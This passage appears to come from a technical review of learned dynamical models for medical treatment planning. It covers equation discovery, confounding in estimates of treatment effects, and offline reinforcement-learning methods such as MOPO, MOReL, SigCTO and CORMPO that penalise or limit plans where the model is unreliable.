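If nobody knows the equation, a program can search for it. SINDy does this by choosing terms from a library, and Göring and colleagues proved that a single trajectory is generally enough to identify the equation if the library contains the right terms. Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018) had earlier used a learned equation to control a simulated machine in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*.

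The equation learner is a small network whose units compute sines, cosines, products and ratios instead of the usual activation functions. A penalty drives most weights to zero, so the trained network can be written out as a short formula. Division is useful for modelling drugs as well as machines, because the Michaelis–Menten equation is a ratio.

The task was to swing up a pole hanging from a cart and balance it upright. The program learned from two 20-second recordings made with random pushes. In these the pole mostly swung near the bottom, so the upright position lay far outside the data. The controller used model predictive control (MPC), trying 1,000 random action sequences in the learned model at every step. With the learned formula as the model, it usually managed the task. With an ordinary neural network, the pole swung round but never came close to balancing.

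The weak point is choosing the right formula. Many candidates fit the data almost equally well, and Sahoo and colleagues prefer the simplest. On randomly generated formulas, this rule failed in most cases. About 40 measurements from the new region were enough to pick out the right candidate from over a hundred, but a doctor planning an untried dose has no such measurements. Even with them, one training run in ten on the pole's equations extrapolated badly.

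### A wrong mechanism fits and then fails

A model with built-in equations will extrapolate from them even if they are wrong. Suppose the body clears a drug at 30q/(200 + q) mg per hour, where q is the amount in the body in mg, so that clearance levels off as the amount rises. At an infusion of 10 mg per hour, the amount settles at 100 mg, and a model that assumes clearance of 0.1q mg per hour reproduces this. If the doctor doubles the infusion, the model predicts that the amount will settle at 200 mg, but it actually settles at 400 mg.

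Maurel and colleagues measured this effect in simulated transplant patients whose clearance of tacrolimus levelled off in the same way. At the current dose, the median error in exposure was 8.7% for equations with proportional clearance and 7.8% for equations with the correct form, too close to reveal a problem. At a different dose, the errors were 29.5% and 9.9%. A neural model with no clearance equation, trained on patients seen at two doses, had an error of 13.2%, so the wrong equation gave worse predictions than no equation. The paper also cites voriconazole, an antifungal drug, for which models that left out this levelling-off gave biased results.

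They propose comparing candidate equations on patients measured at more than one dose. In the simulation, the correct form then scored clearly better on a standard statistical criterion, and the selected model's error at a new dose was 10.9%. They consider learned models most useful when this comparison is impossible, for instance when a hospital applies a published equation without new data at several doses.

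### When the network replaces the known part

A flexible correction can replace part or all of the equation it was meant to correct. In the first example, k = 0.1 with a correction of −0.02q and k = 0.05 with a correction of −0.07q both fit the records perfectly. If the network again levels off above 100 mg, the second model predicts that an infusion of 24 mg per hour will settle at 340 mg instead of the true 200 mg. With k = 0, the known clearance disappears from the model and the predicted amount grows forever. The records give no reason to prefer any of these models. Meir and colleagues describe the same problem in practice, where training often ends up ignoring the physical equations because they restrict the fit.

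Meir and colleagues train their hybrid models in two stages. They first set the constants of the known equations, either from patient characteristics or with a network trained on simulations of those equations, and then freeze them. They then train the correction networks, starting from small weights. They acknowledge that the constants are not necessarily the true ones. They also accept that hybrid models are best suited to cases when the equations are partly adequate, because a pure network may do better if the equations are poor, and adding a network may do harm if they are already good.

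### Constants that routine data cannot settle

Even a correct equation needs the right constants for the patient, and hospitals often measure a drug only once before changing the dose. Suppose a patient receives 100 mg and has 1 mg per litre in the blood ten hours later. Under the one-compartment equation, a volume of 36.8 litres with k = 0.1 fits exactly, but so does a volume of 60.7 litres with k = 0.05. Both predict 2 mg per litre at hour ten if the dose is doubled. But they predict 0.37 and 0.61 mg per litre at hour 20 after the original dose, so they give different answers for how long the patient can wait before the next dose.

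The standard method is Bayesian estimation, which combines the patient's measurement with the range of constants found in earlier patients. It can produce an estimate from one sample, but the estimate relies heavily on the patient being like the earlier ones. Extra samples help only when the problem is too little data. Xu and colleagues describe a simulated chemotherapy study in which the form of the equations prevented the measurements from determining all the constants.

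Routine records add another difficulty because most patients appear on only one regimen. In simulations by Maurel and colleagues, neither of their neural models learned from such records that clearance levels off. Both represented the effect as a trait of the patients who happened to be on the high dose. The team's remedy was again data from the same patient at different doses.

The benefit on real patients has so far been small. Maurel and colleagues predicted tacrolimus exposure at the next hospital visit for 32 transplant recipients. Their models had median errors of 32 to 33% when trained only on simulations. After further training on the other patients' visits, the better model's median error fell to 21.1%, compared with 24.5% for Bayesian estimation with a published equation and 23.4% for assuming that exposure would not change.

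## Does a model that forecasts well also predict the effect of an intervention?

The illness that leads a doctor to treat a patient also affects the outcome. A model fitted to the doctor's records can therefore forecast well, even for new patients, and still be wrong about what would happen if someone overrode the doctor's choice of treatment.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill. A drug cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

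| Patients | Treated | Deaths among the treated | Untreated | Deaths among the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The drug helps both severely and less severely ill patients, yet 33% of treated patients die compared with 18% of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were severely ill before treatment. If the records omit severity, a model fitted to them wrongly estimates that the drug raises the death rate by 15 percentage points. This error is called confounding, and severity is the confounder.

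The model's forecasts are correct. Among new patients of the same doctors, about 33% of the treated and 18% of the untreated will die, so a test on held-out records would confirm the forecasts. Treatment is a useful clue because a doctor who gave it probably thought the patient was severely ill.

The clue disappears once someone other than the doctors sets the treatment. Statisticians write the forecast as E[Y | A = a], the average outcome among patients who happened to receive treatment a, and the result of setting the treatment as E[Y | do(A = a)]. If Y is 1 for a death and 0 otherwise, both are death rates. The forecast for treated patients is 33%, but if every patient received the drug, 22.5% would die, the average of 40% and 5%. If nobody received it, 30% would die. An optimiser using the model would withhold the drug from everyone, because the model's forecast for untreated patients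 is 18%. The actual death rate would then be 30%, higher than the 25.5% under the doctors' present choices.

If the records include severity, an analyst can calculate the death rates separately for severe and mild patients and average them, which gives the correct 22.5% and 30%. Inverse propensity weighting gives the same answer by weighting each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. A treated mild patient had a 20% chance of treatment and counts five times, while a treated severe patient counts 1.25 times. The weighted treated group then has equal numbers of severe and mild patients. A randomised trial produces this balance without weighting, because a coin toss assigns treatment regardless of severity.

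Adjusting for a rough measure of severity may not be enough. Suppose the records contain a blood test that classifies 80% of severe patients and 80% of mild patients correctly, and that doctors judge severity by other means. Adjusting for the test result gives death rates of 30.2% with the drug and 21.2% without it, so the drug still looks harmful. The records would not reveal the mistake, because a hospital where all patients were equally ill and the drug actually raised the death rate from 18% to 33% would produce the same totals.

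### What the records must satisfy

In *Continuous-Time Modeling of Counterfactual Outcomes Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, Seedat, Imrie and colleagues (2022) state three conditions that together allow an analyst to learn the effects of time-varying treatments from records.

Consistency means that the outcome recorded under a treatment is the one that would have followed if someone had set that treatment. It fails if, for example, the records list prescribed doses that patients didn't take. Overlap means that at every moment, whatever the patient's history, there was some chance of treatment and some chance of no treatment. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the records could not show the 50% death rate of untreated severe patients. The last condition, no hidden confounding, means that given the recorded history, the choice of treatment depends on nothing else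 that affects later outcomes. The hospital records that omit severity violate this condition.

Confounding is harder to remove when treatment is repeated over time. A tumour's size in week three, for example, depends on earlier doses and influences the next one. Ignoring tumour size leaves the effect of later doses confounded, but comparing only patients whose tumours were the same size in week three hides the benefit of earlier doses in shrinking the tumour.

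Overlap is also much harder to achieve when the treatment is a whole schedule. Ten weekly decisions about whether to treat allow 1,024 schedules, and ten weekly choices among ten dose levels allow ten billion. If doses can take any value at any time, there are infinitely many schedules, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that overlap is then practically impossible to satisfy.

A dynamical model can avoid this problem. Schneider and colleagues assume that the same equations govern every patient and that the change in the state, apart from random disturbances, depends only on the present state and the present dose. The model can then predict the effect of a schedule that nobody received one short step at a time, and the data need only determine the response to each combination of state and dose along the way. However, the state must contain everything relevant, so this approach would also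 fail if severity were unrecorded. Schneider and colleagues also note that even when the data could in principle determine the dynamics, a finite dataset may give inaccurate estimates.

### Models that separate the treatment from the reasons for it

Researchers first tried to isolate the effect of treatment by changing the model's design. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Intervention Modeling* (Gwak, Sim and colleagues, 2020) uses one component of a neural ODE for the system's own dynamics and another for interventions. In one simulation, where the effects of interventions halved at every time step, the model's error was at least 20 times smaller than that of existing methods. The simulated interventions were random, so there was no confounding. In hospital records, the intervention component would also reflect the doctors' reasons for treating, and Seedat and colleagues point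 out that the method does nothing to prevent this.

Their own model, TE-CDE (treatment effect neural controlled differential equation), tries to correct for confounding. It summarises a patient's history in a list of numbers, Z, which changes according to

dZ = f(Z) d[X, A, Y],

where X stands for the patient's measurements, A for the treatment, Y for the outcome and f for a neural network. Each change in the records moves Z, so the measurements can come at irregular times. To predict the future, a second equation of the same kind takes over, driven only by the treatment plan under consideration, and another network converts Z into a predicted outcome.

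To reduce confounding, TE-CDE also trains a network to predict from Z which treatment the patient received. Training favors a Z that predicts the outcome well but makes the treatment hard to predict. Seedat and colleagues argue that such a "balanced" Z breaks the link between the patient's condition and the treatment.

The hospital example shows a weakness in this argument. The treatment is easy to guess from severity, so a perfectly balanced Z would have to discard severity, and the model would again compare 33% with 18%. Seedat and colleagues respond that their method loses no information because its differential equation can run backwards. But if Z kept all the information, it would still be possible to recover severity from it and guess the likely treatment. Z therefore cannot be both balanced and complete when the patient's condition influences the treatment, and training can only find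 a compromise.

The compromise worked fairly well in simulation. Seedat and colleagues simulated lung tumours under chemotherapy and radiotherapy, training on 10,000 patients. A parameter γ controlled how strongly the chance of treatment depended on average tumour diameter. For a tumour averaging 1.3 cm, the daily chance of chemotherapy is 31% when γ = 2 but only 1.8% when γ = 10, so raising γ strengthens confounding and weakens overlap. Every method's error grew with γ. At γ = 10, TE-CDE's error was 36% lower than that of the next best method, a recurrent network that also uses balancing. TE-CDE did worse without balancing in every test, and the gap widened as γ rose. The models also chose the best treatment less often as confounding grew. The tumour size that guided treatment was in the data, so the tests did not include hidden confounding.

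*Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* presents a 2023 method that learns a distribution of network weights instead of a single set, so it can estimate how uncertain its predictions are. This helps when data are scarce, but it doesn't protect against hidden confounding, since more records from the same hospital would make a model more certain that the drug is harmful.

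*Stabilized Neural Prediction of Potential Outcomes in Continuous Time* (2024) uses inverse propensity weighting instead of balancing. The weights for each decision in a schedule multiply together, so a patient who received a treatment with a 20% chance at each of ten visits would have a weight of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, and could dominate the fit. The paper therefore uses stabilised weights, which are usually calculated by multiplying each weight by the overall frequency of the treatment. If half of all patients are treated, as in the hospital, this reduces each factor of 5 to 2.5 and the ten-visit weight to about 9,500. That is still very large, so weighting can't make up for a lack of overlap.

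### Replacing overlap with an equation

*ODE Discovery for Longitudinal Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Inference* (Kacprzyk, Holt and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called INSITE. INSITE uses SINDy to find one equation for all patients, with a separate version for each type of treatment. It then adjusts the constants to fit each patient's history, with a penalty for moving far from the shared values.

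INSITE does not balance or reweight the data. It assumes that the patient's state follows an ordinary differential equation, that the data include every variable in the equation, and that the library contains the right terms. If these assumptions hold, overlap matters less, because an equation with the right terms also holds in conditions that the data never covered. The requirement to observe every variable serves roughly the same purpose as the condition of no hidden confounding.

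Kacprzyk and colleagues compared INSITE with five treatment-effect methods on simulated patients. Each method predicted six steps ahead under treatments the patients had not received. On four versions of a simple drug-clearance model, where INSITE's library contained every term in the model, its normalised error was 0.02 to 0.05, compared with 0.72 to 0.97 for the best of the other methods. On five versions of a tumour model, where the library lacked necessary terms, including a logarithm, INSITE's error was 0.79 to 0.94, slightly below the best competitor's 0.92 to 1.05.

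Much of the advantage therefore came from knowing the form of the equation. On the most varied group of drug-clearance patients, the error rose from 0.05 to 0.15 when the constants were not tuned, and to 0.43 without separate equations for each treatment. Both INSITE and TE-CDE only predict outcomes for a given plan, so a search over plans could still choose one that looks good only because the prediction is wrong. The evidence also comes mainly from simulations, because real records never show what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment.

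### A competition on unseen controls

Weichwald, Mogensen and colleagues organised a competition, described in *Learning by Doing* (2022), that tested control directly. Entrants received recordings of simulated systems and their control inputs, and had to choose inputs for new situations without experimenting. The organisers then ran the chosen inputs in the true simulators.

In the chemistry track, entrants had to bring one chemical in a network of 15 to a target concentration. They could set eight inputs once, at the start of the reaction. The data came from 12 versions of the network, with 20 noisy runs of each, and the organisers had deliberately built confounding into the recorded inputs. Entrants knew that the equations contained only linear terms and products of two concentrations, but not which terms appeared or what the constants were. In the robotics track, entrants had to build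 controllers for 24 simulated robot arms, using 50 recorded movements of each. At each of 200 time steps, the controller received the arm's state and the next target position. The target movements were of a different kind from those in the data.

The score in the chemistry track combined the distance from the target with a penalty on the inputs, and lower was better. In the robotics track, the organisers scaled the score so that a standard controller that used the true equations scored 1 and doing nothing scored 100.

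| Entrant or comparison | Approach | Chemistry | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution using the true equations | Known model | 0.0872 | 1 |
| Winner of both tracks | Estimated the system's equations | 0.0890 | 0.918 |
| Second place in both tracks | Neural network prediction | 0.3385 | 16.1 |
| Third place, chemistry | Neural network prediction | 0.3386 | – |
| Third place, robotics | Linear approximation with polynomial terms | – | 29.5 |
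| No control | – | 0.9686 | 100 |

The winner inferred the equations that had produced the data and used them to compute the inputs. In chemistry, this method came within about 2% of the score possible with the true equations, while the neural networks that predicted the target's response scored nearly four times worse. Weichwald and colleagues suggest that imposing a structure on the model strongly constrains what it can learn, which helps it stay accurate in new conditions.

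The result is encouraging for equation-based methods, but the conditions suited them. The chemistry entrants knew the family of equations and had measurements of all 15 concentrations in the system. One entrant also won both tracks, so skill may explain part of the margin. Weichwald and colleagues suggest that future competitions should leave more of the system unobserved.

### Recordings without any intervention

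Unlike the competition data, recordings of an undisturbed system contain no interventions. Suppose a quantity x follows dx/dt = −0.1x + bu, where u is the stimulation and b its effect. If u was zero throughout the recording, the data can determine the 0.1 exactly, but b = 1, b = 0 and b = −1 fit equally well, so the recording doesn't show whether stimulation raises x, lowers it or has no effect.

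A designer who has only such recordings must assume how a device acts on the system. This assumption held by construction in Emonds and Koppe's Lorenz-63 tests, but it may not hold in a living brain.

In *A Data‐Driven Closed‐Loop Control Approach to Drive Neural State Transitions*, Emonds, Herberg and colleagues (2026) studied 30 people who had recovered from repeated depression and 30 who had never had it. Participants had two 4.5-minute sessions of functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They rested in one session, and in the other they saw keywords for sad events in their own lives while sad music played. The team reduced activity in 11 brain regions to 66 numbers per scan and fitted a recurrent network to each person's data.

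With the network fixed, the team trained a controller to choose an input to add to the network's state at each step. Acting on one region at a time, the controller had to move simulated activity from states typical of rest to states typical of sadness, or back. The "control energy" is the sum of the squared inputs. For most regions, the models of people who had recovered from depression needed less energy to reach the sad states than those of the comparison group. On the way back to rest, the difference was significant for only three regions, and the recovered group's simulated activity stayed closer to the sad states.

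The researchers measured brain activity and mood, but they assumed the effect of the input. Emonds and colleagues point out that the model includes neither the physics of stimulation nor the action of drugs, and that control energy can't be translated into a current or a dose. Control energy also depends partly on scale. Across the 11 regions, it rose almost in step with region size (a correlation of 0.93), probably because activity in larger regions varied more. The target states were also less distinct than they first appeared. A classifier told rest from sadness with 94% accuracy when the team randomly mixed time points between training and test data, but with only 67% accuracy when the test data came from separate stretches of time. The differences between the groups might therefore help researchers choose questions for a stimulation experiment, but they are not evidence about what stimulation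 would do.

Emonds and Koppe applied a similar method to recordings from macaques. In the larger dataset, a monkey moved its fingers to positions on a screen while electrodes recorded from 96 channels in the motor cortex, the brain area that controls movement, in 12 sessions over more than three years. The model received the target positions as inputs and reproduced finger movements in recordings held out from training. The team then trained a policy to keep the simulated fingers still. The policy could change only the neural activity, so it could affect movement only through the relationship the model had learned between the two.

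In simulation, the policy reduced finger movement in all sessions. In a second dataset, with 182 neurons recorded during a single session of delayed reaching, another policy suppressed most of the predicted hand movement even after the signal to move. Predicted eye movements also changed, although the policy was not designed to change them. Nobody stimulated the monkeys, and Emonds and Koppe describe the result as a proof of concept.

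The study assumed that a device could add any permitted pattern directly to the model's state. Confounding may also affect the learned link between neurons and movement. If an unrecorded brain area drives both the recorded neurons and the muscles, the neurons' activity will predict the movement even if changing that activity has no effect on the movement. The model would still forecast movements well, and the policy would still appear to work in simulation.

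The same gap appears in a study of Alzheimer's disease. In *Learning Patient-Specific Spatial Biomarker Dynamics via Operator Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Progression*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) used data from 100 patients, each scanned three to five times over several years. The scans measured amyloid and tau, two proteins that build up in the disease, and the loss of brain tissue. The team learned from the earlier scans how each of these changes across 68 brain regions, then predicted the later scans with 90% to 94% accuracy (100% minus the relative error). This accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison, because these quantities change slowly and a forecast of no change might also score well. Another network predicted cognitive scores from the loss of tissue with 94% accuracy.

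To simulate treatment, the team subtracted a term d·A from the rate of change of amyloid, and a similar term from the rate for tau. A is the amount of amyloid and d is the treatment strength. The team used neural networks to set d over time for each patient, within a fixed upper limit, to raise the predicted cognitive score while keeping the treatment mild. Treating tau improved the predicted scores more consistently than treating amyloid.

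The accuracy of the forecasts does not support this comparison, because the designers chose the drug terms instead of estimating them from patients' responses. The learned model also assumes that amyloid influences tau, that both influence tissue loss, and that tissue loss alone determines cognition. Amyloid can therefore affect cognition only through the later steps, which may favour treatments aimed at tau. The links between these steps were estimated from untreated progression, so they could also be confounded. Trials of anti-amyloid drugs measure amyloid before and after treatment, so data could replace the assumed term, at least for those drugs.

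## How can a plan be kept where the model is reliable?

Trial data could replace the assumed drug terms in the Alzheimer's study, but a search could still choose a treatment strength that no trial had tested. A designer can discourage such choices with a penalty in the objective, or rule them out with a hard limit. Both require an estimate of where the model is unreliable, and the plan's safety depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

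### A price on uncertainty

In the dose example, the records covered doses up to 0.5, and the search followed the fitted line 1.5u to a dose of 2, which has no benefit. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty of λ(u − 0.5) from the prediction for any dose above 0.5. If λ is greater than 1.5, the penalty rises faster than the predicted benefit and the search stops at 0.5. That dose is safe, but its true benefit is 0.75, compared with 1 at the best dose. If λ is even slightly less than 1.5, the search still goes to 2.

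Researchers call this conservative, or pessimistic, optimisation. Two groups worked out general versions for learned dynamics at about the same time. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from the reward r(x, u), the score for taking action u in state x, and replace it with

r(x, u) − λU(x, u),

where U is an estimate of the model's error. If U is at least as large as the true one-step error for every state and action, and λ is large enough, a policy's total penalised reward in the model can't exceed its total reward in reality. The optimiser then raises a floor under the real result. In the dose example, the line overestimates the benefit of a dose above 0.5 by u(u − 0.5). This is at most 2(u − 0.5) for doses up to 2, so λ = 2 gives such a floor.

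For a long simulation, the theory requires a much larger λ. Under the mildest assumptions, λ is γR/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward a step can earn and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies the weight of the reward at each later step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so a one-step error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, almost all that a step can earn. Researchers therefore usually try several smaller values and keep the one that works best, which gives up the guarantee.

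The model's true error is unknown, so researchers estimate U, usually with an ensemble of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Where data are plentiful, the networks must make similar predictions to fit them, but their predictions can differ elsewhere. In the dose example, the line and the true curve could both fit noisy records. They nearly coincide over the recorded doses and are far apart at a dose of 2, so in this case their disagreement would be an excellent measure of the line's error.

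In MOPO, each network predicts a spread as well as an average, and U is the largest spread (*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, 2026). *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives another common measure, the largest distance between any two networks' predictions. Neither is a true bound on the error, because the networks' predictions can agree and still be wrong. Five separately trained weather networks all wrongly predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken, and an ensemble made up entirely of straight lines would agree on the wrong benefit, 3, at a dose of 2.

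Proving that an uncertainty measure is reliable requires assumptions about the real system. *POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) penalises sequences of treatment decisions and lets the prediction depend on the patient's whole history. It bounds how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one, provided that U covers the model's error for all histories and actions with high probability. It also constructs measures that meet this condition, including one for systems whose next state is a weighted sum of known features plus noise. This measure is large for combinations of history and action unlike those in the records, and it shrinks as records accumulate. If the assumed form is wrong, however, it can shrink even where the error remains large. With the straight line for doses, more patients at low doses would push the estimated uncertainty at a dose of 2 towards zero, while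 the error there would still be 3.

### Unknown regions as a dead end

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a sliding penalty. It divides combinations of state and action into known ones, where the model's one-step error is guaranteed to be small, and unknown ones. In practice, a combination counts as known if the ensemble's disagreement is below the threshold. An unknown combination sends the simulated system to an extra state called HALT, which it never leaves and where it receives a large negative reward at every step. If every dose above 0.5 leads to HALT, the search again chooses 0.5.

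The guarantee limits how far a policy's score in this pessimistic model can exceed its real score to a small amount, which comes from errors inside the known region and in the starting states. It also limits how far the policy can fall short of the best possible one, but this limit depends on both those errors and how soon the best policy would take an unknown action. If it would do so at step T, the bound includes a term proportional to γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.90 at step 10 and 0.007 at step 500. More records of the same kind shrink the other terms but not this one, so a hospital that keeps repeating its usual schedules doesn't get closer to an unusual best treatment.

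On standard tests with simulated robots, MOReL had the best score in 12 of 20 settings. Yu, Thomas and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty, which lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar conditions, whereas a policy gets no credit for returning under HALT.

A simpler variant ends the simulation at the first unknown action. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to entering a HALT state with a reward of zero. Ending the simulation this way discourages unknown actions only if ordinary steps earn positive rewards. If a cancer objective adds a penalty for every day with a tumour, ending early would improve the score, so the search would favour unknown actions.

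### A penalty on whole treatment plans

Schneider and colleagues' SigCTO method adapts these ideas to treatment plans in continuous time. It models patients with a neural stochastic differential equation. A plan is a list of treatment times and doses, which SigCTO adjusts by direct shooting. It derives its penalty from an exact formula for the gap between a plan's true and predicted objective values.

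Suppose a patient clears a drug at a rate of 0.1 per hour, the model's rate is 0.12, and a plan is scored by the amount of drug left after ten hours. Starting from 100 mg with no further doses, the true score is 36.8 mg and the predicted score is 30.1 mg. Following the model for the first five hours and the real patient for the next five gives 33.3 mg. Using the model for the first half therefore lowers the score by 3.5 mg, and using it for the second half as well lowers it by another 3.2 mg, which together account for the whole gap of 6.7 mg.

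The general formula works in the same way. Schneider and colleagues divide the treatment period into intervals. For each interval, they start the model and the real system from the state the model has reached and give both the same doses. At the end of the interval, they add the true cost of continuing the plan from the state each has reached. The difference between the two totals is the interval's one-step discrepancy, and these discrepancies add up to the total gap.

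Nobody can calculate these discrepancies directly, because they depend on the true cost of the rest of the plan. SigCTO replaces each with the distance between two probability distributions, one for the patient's real path over the interval and one for the model's. It compares paths by their signatures, which are lists of numbers obtained by repeated integration that capture the order of changes as well as their size. The distance is small if the average signatures of real and simulated paths are close. Schneider and colleagues estimate it from held-out patients' records. The estimate is valid if, for example, doctors set the treatment for each interval based on the patient's state at the start of that interval. A doctor who changes the dose midway because the patient is getting worse would break this condition.

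The search then minimises the predicted cost plus λR, where R is the sum of these distances. A constant c converts the distances into cost. If λ is at least c, the objective is an upper bound on the true cost. This limits the chosen plan's loss compared with the truly best plan:

loss ≤ (c + λ) × R(best plan).

The chosen plan's true cost is at most its penalised cost, which is at most the best plan's penalised cost because the search minimises penalised cost. The best plan's predicted cost exceeds its true cost by at most c × R, and its penalty adds λ × R, so the loss from using the chosen plan instead of the best one is at most (c + λ) × R. In the dose example, where c = λ = 2 and the best dose is 0.5 beyond the records, this bound is 2, while the actual loss is 0.25. The guarantee is loose, and it is useful only if the best plan resembles past treatment. The constant c also depends on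 the unknown true costs, so a designer has to guess how large λ must be.

### What SigCTO achieved

Schneider and colleagues tested SigCTO on two simulators. One simulates lung cancer under chemotherapy and radiotherapy, and the aim is either to minimise the final tumour size or to shrink the tumour by 70%, while limiting treatment. The other simulates Covid-19 patients who receive a single dose of the steroid dexamethasone, and the aim is to follow a target course of disease. For comparison, they used each of two models that only predict outcomes, TE-CDE and INSITE, to pick the plan with the lowest predicted cost from a list of 100. The table shows the square root of the true cost, averaged over 15 starting points.

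| Method | Smallest tumour | 70% reduction | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TE-CDE, best of 100 plans | 16.78 | 13.18 | 4.07 |
| INSITE, best of 100 plans | 16.09 | 11.94 | 4.75 |
| SigCTO without penalty, best of 100 plans | 16.80 | 12.59 | 3.98 |
| SigCTO with penalty, free search | 12.95 | 8.03 | 3.18 |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the last row also uses a different search and the results varied widely between starting points. A cleaner comparison changed only the penalty, keeping the same model and free search, and divided each plan's true cost by that of the unpenalised plan. With λ = 100, SigCTO's penalty gave a ratio of 0.07 on the first cancer task and 0.19 on the second, while a penalty on ensemble uncertainty, modelled on MOPO, gave 0.39 and 0.66. On the Covid-19 task with λ = 1,000, SigCTO's ratio was 0.52, while the ensemble penalty's was 11.9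 with a standard deviation of 33, which suggests that a few of the ensemble penalty's plans had extremely high costs.

A larger penalty λ did not always help. With one choice of kernel (the function that measures similarity between paths), costs on both cancer tasks rose again at λ = 1,000. Dividing the treatment into more intervals made the penalised plans for the 70% target worse, though they were still better than the unpenalised ones.

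The more serious failures came when the assumptions did not hold. With unrecorded state variables or strong confounding, the penalty could make a plan worse than having no penalty. It measures the mismatch between the model and the records, and a model fitted to confounded records can match them perfectly. In the hospital example where a helpful drug looked harmful, such a penalty would not have counted against withholding the drug.

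Schneider and colleagues also used 10,826 records of patients with septic shock, a life-threatening fall in blood pressure caused by infection. The records list 14 measurements and two treatments, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, at four-hour intervals. Nobody could try SigCTO's new plans on these patients, so the team tested its components on held-out records. The model's predicted costs had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the observed costs, compared with 0.66 for INSITE and −0.10 for TE-CDE, and its average error was about half of INSITE's. The penalty's correlation with the mismatch between predicted and observed paths was only 0.26. It therefore carries some information about error in real patients, but such a weak signal on plans that doctors followed gives little reassurance about new plans.

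### Staying where the records are dense

In medicine, an ensemble penalty can discourage a treatment that doctors have given thousands of times. If a patient's blood pressure naturally fluctuates, a network that predicts a spread will predict a wide one, which raises the penalty. Instead, Tumay, Sun and colleagues measure the density of the records in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025). Their method, CORMPO, places a small bump at every recorded combination of state and action and adds up the bumps. The height of the sum, p, shows how well the records cover a point. The penalty is λ(τ − log p), where τ is a threshold, so combinations with log p above τ receive a bonus.

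The application is controlling a small pump that helps a failing heart. As the patient recovers, doctors lower the pump's level in steps, a process called weaning. The data came from 379 patients and included 12 measurements, such as arterial pressure and heart rate. The policy chose a pump level from 2 to 9. The reward combined the patient's stability, a penalty for abrupt changes in level, and a weaning score for lowering the level while the patient is stable. The guarantee resembles MOPO's, but it depends on the assumption that the model's error grows at most in proportion to the shortfall in density, plus a constant.

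| Policy | Stability (higher is better) | Abrupt changes (lower is better) | Weaning score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Imitation of the doctors | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| Learned model, no penalty | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
| Ensemble penalty (MOPO) | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| Density penalty (CORMPO) | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

None of these policies treated a patient. Each number is an average over 1,000 simulated six-hour episodes in a "digital twin", a neural network that the team trained on the same dataset. Even the doctors' scores come from replaying their decisions in this network. Records of unstable patients at low pump levels are rare, so the twin is least reliable where a weaning mistake would do most harm. CORMPO's training reward also included the measures in the last two columns, so the density penalty may not account for the whole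 gain. The paper gives two definitions of the measure of abrupt changes, one counting only jumps of more than two levels and the other counting every change. If the measure counts every change, a score of 0.018 means CORMPO hardly changed the pump level. Tumay and colleagues note that a score of zero is undesirable because weaning requires lowering the level.

A test with artificial noise supports the argument for density more directly. Adding noise to 80% of the transitions in a synthetic dataset lowered MOPO's stability score by 10.6% and CORMPO's by 0.1%.

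A follow-up, *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compared five ways of estimating density on the same task, again in simulation. No method was best on all three measures. CORMPO made the fewest changes to the pump, but two policies with neural density estimates kept patients more stable. Better detection of unfamiliar states usually produced better policies, though in simulated robot tasks with uncertain dynamics, a poor detector that penalised almost everything could do better. The team chose λ by running 100 trial episodes in the simulator, which a hospital can't do with patients.

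### Hard limits

A large enough predicted benefit can outweigh a penalty, so engineers often prefer limits that the plan may not cross. The simplest is a state constraint, such as keeping the amount of drug in the body below 100 mg. It guarantees only that the model's prediction stays below the limit. If the model has a clearance rate of 0.12 per hour and the true rate is 0.1, an infusion of 12 mg per hour settles at 100 mg in the model and at 120 mg in the patient. Limits on the size of actions have a similar weakness, as they did for Tian and colleagues' planner in the two-room task.

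Robust model predictive control (MPC) plans for a range of possible errors. Suppose the designer knows that the model's rate of change is never wrong by more than 0.5 mg per hour. With clearance of 0.1 per hour, the gap between patient and model can never exceed 5 mg, as calculated earlier. If the controller keeps the prediction below 95 mg, the patient stays below 100 mg whatever the error within that bound. The error bound that Tsukamoto and Chung proved for robots could supply such a margin. The guarantee fails if the assumed bound is wrong anywhere the system goes, and a loose bound makes the controller too conservative or leaves it with no permissible plan.

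A safety filter can be added to any policy. It checks each proposed action and replaces it if a score, such as ensemble disagreement, is above a threshold. Conformal prediction can set the threshold. The designer scores, say, 99 held-out examples and takes the 90th smallest score as the threshold. If a new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones (roughly, it comes from the same source in the same way), the filter accepts it with a probability of at least 90%.

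This guarantee limits how often the filter rejects familiar cases, but it does not ensure that the filter will reject unfamiliar ones. Applying the same procedure to prediction errors gives a bound on the error of a new prediction. In the dose example, the held-out errors never exceed 0.0625, so neither does the bound. It holds for new patients of the same doctors, but at a dose of 2 the error is at least 48 times the bound. An optimised plan breaks exchangeability because it is meant to change which states and actions occur.

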